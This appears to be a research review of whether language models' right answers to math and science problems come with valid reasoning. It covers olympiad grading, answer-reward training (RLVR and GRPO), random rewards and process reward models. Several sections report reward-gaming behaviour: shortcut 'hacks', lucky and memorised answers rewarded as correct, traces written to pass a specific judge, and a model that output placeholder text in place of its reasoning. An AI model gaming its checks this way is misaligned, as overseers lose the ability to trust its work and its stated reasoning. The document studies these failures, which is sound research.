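On inequality problems, models gave correct answers far more often than sound reasoning. For *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) commissioned 200 new problems from olympiad medallists, each requiring either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions. xAI's Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of them correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed a check of the steps, so about 92% of its correct answers came with flawed reasoning. OpenAI's o1 got both the answer and the steps right on 8.0% of the problems, and its successor o3 did so on about 31%.

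One reason is that these answers are much easier to find than to prove. Suppose the question is how *a* + *b* compares with 2√(*ab*) for positive numbers. Trying *a* = *b* = 1 gives 2 and 2, and *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 gives 5 and 4. These two cases are enough to pick "greater than or equal to" from the six options, but they don't prove that the relation holds for all positive numbers.

The judging was also strict, since a solution had to pass five model judges. One compared the answer with the key, and each of the other four checked the steps for one kind of flaw: reliance on special cases, logical gaps, unjustified rounding or arithmetic errors. The arithmetic judge agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, while the other three step judges reached 91% to 96%. Requiring a solution to pass every judge can compound such mistakes. If four judges each wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions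 independently, together they would reject about 19%. The judges also checked for a complete derivation, although the problems call for a constant or a relation, not a proof.

A terse solution can be valid. "3 × 21 = 63" correctly adds the multiples of 3 up to 20, even though it doesn't explain where the 21 comes from. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had models solve competition problems with a full written argument, then again with a prompt that strongly pushed for brevity. With the second prompt, the share of solutions that were both correct and complete fell by a median of 10.9 points across 11 models, and by 31.7 points for the model with the largest drop. According to Petrov and colleagues, the models had begun to skip critical steps or to assert them without proof. A judge who sees only the text can't tell whether the model could have supplied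 a missing step.

Human judges with guidelines on which omissions were acceptable found smaller gaps. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their country's selection, marked more than 5,000 solutions as correct or incorrect. For 112 problems with final answers, the models had to write full solutions, and the judges saw only those that ended in the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its accuracy when a valid proof was also required. OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, and only 59.5% of its answers came with a valid proof. Depending on how one reads these figures, between 30% and 40% of o3's right answers lacked a valid proof.

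The two models had similar accuracy on final answers, so comparing those scores could not have shown which one wrote better proofs. Gemini's loss is small enough that some of it may be judging error. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which suggests that each was wrong about 5% of the time. A model whose proofs were all valid would therefore have appeared to lose about 5%.

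Some results cited as evidence of this gap measure something else. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), Mahdavi and colleagues graded models by hand on 455 candidate problems from IMO shortlists. Dekoninck and colleagues report that no model exceeded 5%. These problems require proofs, and the score counts complete solutions, so it also reflects problems on which the models made no progress. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini solved almost 20% of the shortlist problems. Comparing scores from two different tests also fails to measure the gap. Arkoudas and Batzoglou contrast a reported 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME with 6% on one of their formal logic tasks. This shows that o4-mini was bad at writing formal proofs, but not that its AIME answers rested on bad reasoning.

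### More attempts, more lucky answers

Flawed solutions that reach the right answer matter more when a model gets many attempts. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind Llama and Qwen models' correct answers on problems that ask for a final answer. The annotators looked for jumps in reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Even so, they found flawed solutions for every model, problem set and search method.

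Generating more solutions and selecting the best one raised accuracy but did not close the gap between answers and reasoning. The gap was especially wide for pass@k, where one lucky attempt is enough. Suppose that a model cannot solve a problem but has a 2% chance of hitting the answer by luck. In 256 attempts, it will hit the answer at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99.4\%$$

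The small model that Mang and colleagues trained on final answers reached the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 57.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, but Gemini found a sound solution among those attempts for only 26.7%. So Gemini found no sound solution for more than half of the problems that the usual measure counts as solved. After the training with problem-specific criteria, the two figures were 83.9% and 62.6%.

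### Models of 2026

Studies of newer models give lower figures, though they again use different rules. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Petrov and colleagues' results on 382 competition problems also set a limit on the flawed share.

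| Study | Who judged | What counted as a flaw | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physicists and language models; the lead author settled disputes | Any false step, even a harmless one, but not a missing justification | 16% (24 of 154, three models together) |
| Ren and colleagues | Language models | A shortcut in place of the intended derivation | 11% for Kimi K3, 21% for GPT-5.5 |
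| Petrov and colleagues | A language model | An incomplete argument | At most 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The models in the physics study had to number their steps but did not have to write a proof. Deciding whether a step was false was difficult even for experts. The physicists' labels and those from a debate between language models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases in which a solution with a right answer contained one. Another reviewer could easily change the 16% figure by a few points. The same close reading also revealed another problem for answer checkers, since 16 of 99 questions had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

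Ren and colleagues use a broader idea of a flaw. In one of their examples, a problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied the candidates until the product matched. They classify this as a "hack", because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the matching product fully justifies the answer, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. They also count guessing a general formula from three cases, which, unlike this search, is unsound because the formula may fail in other cases.

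On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, the automatic judges found only 61% of the shortcuts, and Ren and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are lower bounds. I don't think this follows, because the judges also flagged many solutions that the experts had accepted. The judges flagged 32.4% of solutions in total and the experts flagged 35.2%, so about a third of the judges' flags must have been wrong, and these nearly offset the shortcuts the judges missed.

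Instructions made a large difference here too. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation:

| | Usual prompt | Prompt against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50.6% | 37.3% |
| Right answers without a shortcut | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Flawed share of right answers | 19% | 6% |
| Abstentions | 0% | 27.3% |

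Most of the lost answers had depended on shortcuts. A model that can abstain has less reason to guess, but an ordinary answer checker gives zero for both abstentions and wrong answers, so guessing can only increase the model's reward.

Petrov and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a right answer with a complete argument for 93.4% of their problems. Its accuracy on answers alone can't exceed 100%, so at most 6.6% of its right answers lacked such an argument. This limit depends on a fairly weak model judge, which judged 93.5% of 200 solutions correctly in a separate check. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 60.7%, the same calculation gives a limit of 39%, too high to be informative.

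This is the closest match to the Open Proof Corpus, since both studies required full solutions and used problems from MathArena. A limit of 7% is a big improvement on o3's 30% to 40% in 2025, but it could be only a small improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 8% that year.

Difficulty matters at least as much as the age of the model. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw the same trend in 2025 with human judges. Small models can apparently do badly even on easy material. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) classified between 44% and 63% of right answers to GSM8K's school word problems as flawed for three older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Those figures depend on the choice of 0.8 as the cut-off on a reasoning score.

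### Contests marked by people

Proof contests can be used to check all these automatic judges. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), the best model earned about 30% of the points at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and most models earned less than 5%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% at the 2026 olympiad, compared with 92.3% on contests that ask only for final answers. GPT-5.5's proofs clearly no longer lag far behind its final answers, but the two scores don't show that its proofs are better, because the problems differ.

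Three language models marked these solutions first, and people then reviewed every solution. The human review was necessary because small problems with the wording of the marking schemes had often led the models to mark incorrectly. However, the reviewers could read the models' explanations, so their marks weren't fully independent.

The full score that Chen reported for RedNote's model at the 2026 IMO apparently came from official marking. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the contest's organisers received the solutions for assessment and that no human helped during the test. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. But six problems are a small sample, and a system whose proofs fail one time in ten would still get all six right about half the time.

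Results on more advanced mathematics are more mixed. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models were close to perfect in fields where a standard procedure leads to the proof, but their results varied widely across subfields of discrete mathematics.

In June 2026, referees graded the models' proofs for First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. The best model scored 6 out of 10 according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), or "six or seven" according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

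## Does rewarding correct answers make the reasoning sounder?

An answer checker evaluates only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation. Training on this reward could still improve the reasoning, because careful derivations reach the right answer more often. Researchers disagree about how much it does so in practice.

### Why sound reasoning should gain

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose that a share *p* of the policy's traces for a problem are sound. Sound traces lead to the right answer with probability *a*, and unsound ones with probability *b*. The mean reward is then

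$$\mu = pa + (1-p)b$$

In a large group, GRPO gives sound traces an average advantage of (*a* − μ)/σ and unsound ones (*b* − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Substituting the mean gives

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

If *a* is greater than *b*, the first is positive and the second is negative, so the update favors sound traces on average. Wen and colleagues expect *a* to be greater than *b* for most problems because models have already learned a good deal of knowledge and logic in pretraining.

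For example, suppose 30% of the traces are sound, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2. The mean reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.49. Sound traces get an average advantage of about +1.00 and unsound ones about −0.43.

This is the earlier formula for random verifier errors. When the goal is sound reasoning, an answer checker wrongly accepts a share *b* of the unsound traces and wrongly rejects a share 1 − *a* of the sound ones, so Youden's index *J* is *a* − *b*, or 0.7 in the example. As before, a high *J* offers little protection against errors that the policy can learn to produce.

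### What the average hides

GRPO assigns advantages to single responses, and the advantage depends only on the answer:

| Trace | Answer | Share of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 27% | +1.20 |
| Sound | Wrong | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound | Right | 14% | +1.20 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 56% | −0.83 |

About a third of the passing responses (14 of every 41) have unsound traces, and each gets the same +1.20 advantage as a passing response with a sound trace. Suppose all of these unsound traces use one shortcut that always works on this problem. The shortcut's average advantage is then +1.20, while sound traces average +1.00 because they sometimes end in a slip. The shortcut therefore becomes more common relative to sound reasoning, even though unsound traces as a whole become rarer. If the lucky answers instead come from many different mistakes, the policy has no single shortcut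 to learn.

Memorised answers can reverse the signs of the advantages. A policy that remembers the answer might reach it in 80% of its unsound traces, while sound but long derivations reach it only 50% of the time. If 30% of traces are sound, the mean reward is 0.71, and the average advantage is −0.46 for sound traces and +0.20 for unsound ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail in this way when a model has biases or false beliefs from pretraining. They suspect such failures explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages.

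### Measurements on a 32-billion-parameter model

Wen and colleagues tested their prediction by repeating DAPO, a published training recipe. It trains Qwen2.5-32B, a base model (one that has only been pretrained), on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged whether each reasoning trace was sound. Among responses with the right answer, the share with a sound trace rose from the earliest steps of training. It also rose on AIME problems outside the training set.

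However, even after about 400 steps, when the policy answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time, the median share of sound traces among those right answers was only about 0.7. By then, the reward puts little pressure on the policy to reason more soundly. If 99% of responses to a problem pass and 30% of the passing traces are unsound, then at least 97% of the unsound traces must reach the right answer. The difference between *a* and *b* is therefore at most 0.03, and once every response passes, all the advantages are zero.

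The measured rise in soundness also depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues point out that the policy may have learned to write traces in which this particular judge can't find errors. The judge was also told to count missing steps as flaws, so some of the improvement could come from fuller explanations. Judging each trace three times reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones.

Another of their experiments relies less on the judge. They taught fresh copies of the base model to imitate traces from different stages of training. Copies that imitated later traces scored higher on the AIME, and imitating the fully trained model's traces was enough to match its accuracy. Even traces the judge had marked as flawed became more useful for teaching as training went on. The traces had clearly improved in some way, but more frequent checking of results could make them more useful without making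 every step valid.

### New ability or better odds?

Researchers also dispute whether training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at finding solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. In one training run, the success rate on training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

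An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Chance per attempt, after training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| pass@256, before training | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| pass@256, after training | 100% | 23% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model and that training narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, so the limit came from the training method, not the size of the network.

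The fall on Problem B is a real loss only if the rare successes were valid solutions rather than lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and a trace that the judge accepts. By this measure, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts.

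One of their examples involves rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square. It then placed the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, but still got the correct answer, 480.

Yue and colleagues checked for such cases by hand and found fewer. Of the hardest 2024 AIME problems that the base model solved, five out of six had at least one valid trace, leaving aside one unclear case, compared with four out of six for the trained model. These human checks covered very few problems, while Wen and colleagues covered many more with a fallible judge. Wen and colleagues' stricter measure didn't favor training everywhere. It showed little difference on two easier sets of problems, and none on a set with many physics questions. When training started from a model that had already imitated a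 stronger one, the advantage in mathematics disappeared when the models had many attempts.

Programming is a better test because a guess rarely passes a whole test suite, but the results still conflict. Yue and colleagues saw the base models catch up here too, whereas Wen and colleagues found that two other trained models, each with 7 billion parameters, kept their lead through 1,024 attempts. The models had different starting points and training methods, so the outcome may depend on how they were trained.

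Reinforcement learning seems able to take a model beyond its starting abilities. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, a small model that had always failed on the star-shaped graphs learned to solve them once the training set included easier graphs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the same approach. Yue and colleagues' evidence supports only the claim that many standard training runs of the time mostly raised the probability of solutions the models could already produce. They leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

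### Why random rewards can raise scores

Higher scores after training with rewards for correct answers do not by themselves show that the model's reasoning is sounder, because rewards unrelated to correctness can also raise scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

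Part of the explanation is that the model's starting score was too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the usual chat format made the model much less accurate before training. Without that format, it already scored close to the level it reached after training, so much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format.

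The model had probably also seen the test problems before. Wu and colleagues gave a closely related model, Qwen2.5-7B, the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" from one problem. It completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. They repeated this test with the first 60% of every problem:

| Model and problem set | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Right answer from the partial problem |
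|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer problems | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, newer problems | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved accuracy, beyond their estimate of the untrained model's ceiling. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that memorisation was the main reason random rewards had worked. But long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways. The model might have useful habits for competition problems that random rewards can bring out, but none for arithmetic.

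A third explanation is *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards give every kind of response an average advantage of zero, but clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues suggested that this strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which would help if those tendencies are good.

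Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and argue that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their experiments, clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but this alone did not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in another Qwen model, QwQ, so memorisation by one family of models can't be the whole explanation. They note that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gains and attributed the reported ones to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

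*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the prompt and the starting model more. In one experiment, a model received random rewards while training on prompts made of meaningless tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a math problem sharply changed the result, though the rewards were still random. The paper proposes that a prompt can bring out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

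Correct rewards did better in both Shao and colleagues' experiment and the one with new arithmetic problems, so they are not useless. But a higher score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that the reward improved the reasoning.

### Problems that the policy solves only by luck

Some problems stay unsolved even when the policy occasionally gets them right and earns a reward. In Chen, He and Zhao (2026), *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, the focus is on problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. A problem counts as *unlearnable* if the policy found the right answer at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. The table shows the shares of hard problems that fell into the same group in three separate training runs, except that the last column counts problems that went unsolved throughout any one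 of the runs:

| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | Never solved during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

A shortage of correct responses does not seem to explain the gap between the learned and unlearnable problems. The gap remained when Chen and colleagues gave every problem exactly one correct response in each group of eight, reusing old ones where necessary. Relaxing the clipping limit, removing the penalty for drift and sampling 64 responses per problem did not close it either.

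The successful traces suggest a better explanation. One problem asks for the volume of the region where |*x* + *y* + *z*| + |*x* + *y* − *z*| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The left side is twice the larger of *x* + *y* and *z*, so the condition means that *x* + *y* ≤ 4 and *z* ≤ 4. The region is therefore a prism with a triangular base of area 8, a height of 4 and a volume of 32. The model instead described the region as a square of side 16, computed an area of 256, and multiplied it by 1/8 for no valid reason. This also gives 32, so the response passed.

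A policy that learned this argument would gain nothing on other problems. The theorem doesn't help here either, because if none of the traces is sound, training has no sound reasoning to strengthen. Chen and colleagues found that successful responses to unlearnable problems had lower-quality reasoning from the start, according to ratings by GPT-5-mini. During training, the quality improved substantially on the problems the policy learned, but much less on the unlearnable ones.

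For unlearnable problems, the parameter changes that successful responses would produce had little in common with those for other problems, so progress elsewhere didn't transfer. Even training on similar problems and simpler subproblems written by GPT-5 helped very little. In longer runs, the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly jumped, but accuracy on other problems fell at the same time, as might happen if the policy were memorising answers. All three models were small, and a stronger model would presumably find sound solutions to many of the same problems.

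### Two tasks with more revealing answers

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, avoided needing a judge by choosing tasks in which the answer is a number but a program can also check the solution behind it. In activity scheduling, the model has to choose as many activities as possible that don't overlap in time. In the longest increasing subsequence task, it has to pick as many numbers as possible from a list, keeping their order, so that each is larger than the one before. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606 and the answer is 3. Each problem had only one best solution.

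Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on activity scheduling, rewarding it only for the correct number, not for the schedule. The schedules improved too. The trained model found the exact schedule at least once in 256 attempts for about 64% of the test problems, compared with 14% before training. Its most common schedule was right for 34% of problems, up from 0.4%. This is good evidence for the optimistic view that rewarding correct answers makes the reasoning sounder. However, the grading program marked schedules in an unreadable format as wrong, so better formatting may explain part of the gain.

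The same reward had a different effect on the subsequence task. After a few updates, the policy stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short final answers. Its answers became more accurate, but it didn't get better at finding the subsequence itself. A small bonus for keeping the expected format kept the responses from getting shorter but didn't fix this.

The theorem may explain this. The lists had at most 16 numbers, so an estimate of the length would often be right, while a written derivation can go wrong in many places. If estimates are right more often than attempted derivations, *b* exceeds *a*, and the reward favors estimating.

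Alam and Rastogi also argue that the trained model used heuristics, because a statistical model could predict its answers from features of the list. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the features came from algorithms for solving the task, including one that finds the exact length. The answers of a model that solved every problem correctly would therefore be predictable too.

Rewarding the exact solution worked better than rewarding the number, which is small and much easier to guess. With the exact-solution reward, the most common subsequence was right for 42% of problems instead of about 8%, and the most common schedule for 72% instead of 34%.

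Even then, the written reasoning did not fully account for the answers. The standard method for activity scheduling starts by sorting the activities by finishing time. The trained model often began with a list that looked sorted, but the order was exactly right in only about 2% of cases, far less often than the final schedules were. A partly sorted list can be enough to find the right schedule, but the model can't have been carrying out the standard method as written. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only correct sorting, the model began to give the sorted list as its final schedule, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

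### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace can be sound without influencing the answer, because the model may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it. Reading a sound trace therefore doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its conclusion.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures this influence by cutting a trace short and making the model answer immediately. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first *k* tokens of a trace with *T* tokens. The *causal importance* of the trace is

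$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how different two probabilities are, and is 0 if they are equal. If the answer is as likely at the beginning as at the end, causal importance is 0, and the reasoning made no difference.

A second measure, *sufficiency*, tests whether the trace contains enough information to recover the answer. Another model reads the trace with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. If the model gives the same answer both times, the trace counts as sufficient.

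Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues applied both measures to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained separately on each of 40 tasks from REASONING GYM. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, in place of its reasoning.

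The model didn't need to write any reasoning for many of these tasks. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a copy trained to answer directly scored about 5 percentage points higher on average than the one trained to reason first. On tasks where at least one measure ended up high, the copy trained to reason scored 18 points higher. So outcome rewards tended to preserve reasoning only on tasks where it helped.

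These results measure something different from what Wen and colleagues measured, so the findings don't conflict. Low causal importance may only mean that the task was easy enough to do without written steps. Sound reasoning can also have low sufficiency. For example, a trace may refer to "the given matrix" without copying it, so a reader who can't see the question can't follow it.

The pattern also differed for harder problems and a larger model. On the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. With a 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally rose during training, although causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks.

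Yu and colleagues found two ways to keep the traces informative. The first was to have the model imitate 64 traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini before the same reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, causal importance then reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1, and accuracy improved. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which generally raised both measures, with about the same accuracy and no need for example traces. But a trace can influence the answer and make it easy to recover while containing a false step, so neither reward directly tests whether the reasoning is valid.

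## Can the intermediate steps be checked?

A process reward scores the steps of a response, so it can target the validity of the reasoning directly. It needs a verifier that detects bad steps, which is harder to build than an answer checker.

### Why steps are harder to check than answers

An answer checker needs one stored answer per problem. Steps can't be reliably checked against one stored solution, because most problems have several valid solutions. For example, one way to add the multiples of 3 up to 20 is from left to right, which gives the running totals 9, 18, 30 and 45. Another is to pair 3 with 18, 6 with 15 and 9 with 12, which gives 21 three times. Both methods reach 63, but a checker that stored the intermediate results of one would reject the other. Solutions also leave steps out, and whether an omission is a gap depends on what the reader can fill in.

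Long reasoning traces are also harder to check because they include attempts that the model later abandons. Suppose a trace on the cubic *x*³ − 4*x*² − 19*x* − 14 = 0 tries *x* = 2, gets −60 and moves on. The final argument doesn't use the wrong guess, so it doesn't make that argument wrong. Penalising every wrong guess would discourage useful exploration, but a verifier can only ignore abandoned attempts if it can tell which lines the model abandoned.

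Labellers can also disagree about what makes a step good. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores the steps of models that search for documents and then answer a question. In its audit, labellers agreed almost perfectly on the steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but very little on reasoning steps (0.12). They had to decide whether a reasoning step added useful new information, which is a matter of opinion.

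### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K's school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators read a problem, its reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the model's first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. All steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

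The labels served to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which predicts after each step whether the solution is still correct. An *outcome reward model* instead predicts whether the final answer will be right. In reinforcement learning, the policy sampled many solutions or steps and learned to imitate the ones that the reward favored. At test time, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem and submitted one. The last column gives the share of right answers with at least one flawed step, as judged by people:

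| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Most common answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

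Uesato and colleagues contrast the 12.4% with the 3.8% and conclude that sound reasoning requires process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They count learning from human solutions as process feedback, and that learning seems to have mattered more than the process reward model. A model that imitated human solutions and then learned only from final answers did just as well, at 3.7%, when an outcome reward model chose its solutions. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions also matched people's step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from.

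These percentages average the verdicts of two raters, who often disagreed. For the model with 12.4%, both raters found a flaw in only 2.1% of solutions, while at least one did in 22.8%. So in about nine in ten flagged solutions, only one rater found a flaw.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on harder problems. OpenAI's labellers rated each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for valid steps that were misleading or unhelpful. The training labels stopped at the first error. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team showed labellers wrong-answer solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) scored highly, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step. In a simulation, labelling solutions at random required about 2.6 times as much data as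 a similar selection method.

The team scored a solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct. This penalises longer solutions. If each step has a 98% probability of being correct, a five-step solution scores 0.90 and a 20-step solution scores 0.67. Other researchers use the lowest step score instead.

A model based on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and its lead over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, 72.9% of the PRM's choices were correct, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

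This is good evidence that step labels help to find right answers, but weaker evidence that they help to find sound reasoning, because Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. They also chose not to use reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions could not learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

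### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic test. A language model starts from a given step and completes the solution *N* times. If *a*ⱼ is the answer of completion *j* and *a*\* is the reference answer, the step's soft score is

$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

which is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A simpler hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

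Suppose a response to the problem of summing multiples of 3 contains the false step 3 + 6 + 9 = 19. Of eight completions, six correct the error or restart the addition and reach 63, while two carry the error forward and reach 64. The step still gets a soft score of 6/8 = 0.75 and a hard label of 1.

A valid step can also get a low score. To solve the cubic above, a response might substitute *x* = *y* + 4/3, which removes the squared term. This starts a standard method, but the method leads to cube roots of complex numbers. If all eight completions fail at that point, the step scores 0.

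The scores therefore measure *recoverability*, or how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from that point. Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. These scores are useful for deciding which attempt to continue, but they don't show that a step is valid. A stronger model will also recover from more invalid steps, so better completions don't necessarily make the labels better measures of validity.

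Hard labels mark more invalid steps as good as the number of completions grows. If a model recovers from an invalid step with probability *q*, the step is labelled good with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. For *q* = 0.2, this is 59% with four completions and 83% with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with their own labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. Accuracy reached 86% with four completions and declined with more. They measured this with a 70-billion-parameter model, but most of their work used labels from a 7-billion-parameter model with eight completions. The 86% may therefore overstate the quality of those labels, especially on the harder MATH problems.

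A later check found a similar error rate in software testing. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to write software tests, using step labels produced by sampling. People corrected 46 of 450 labels (10.2%).

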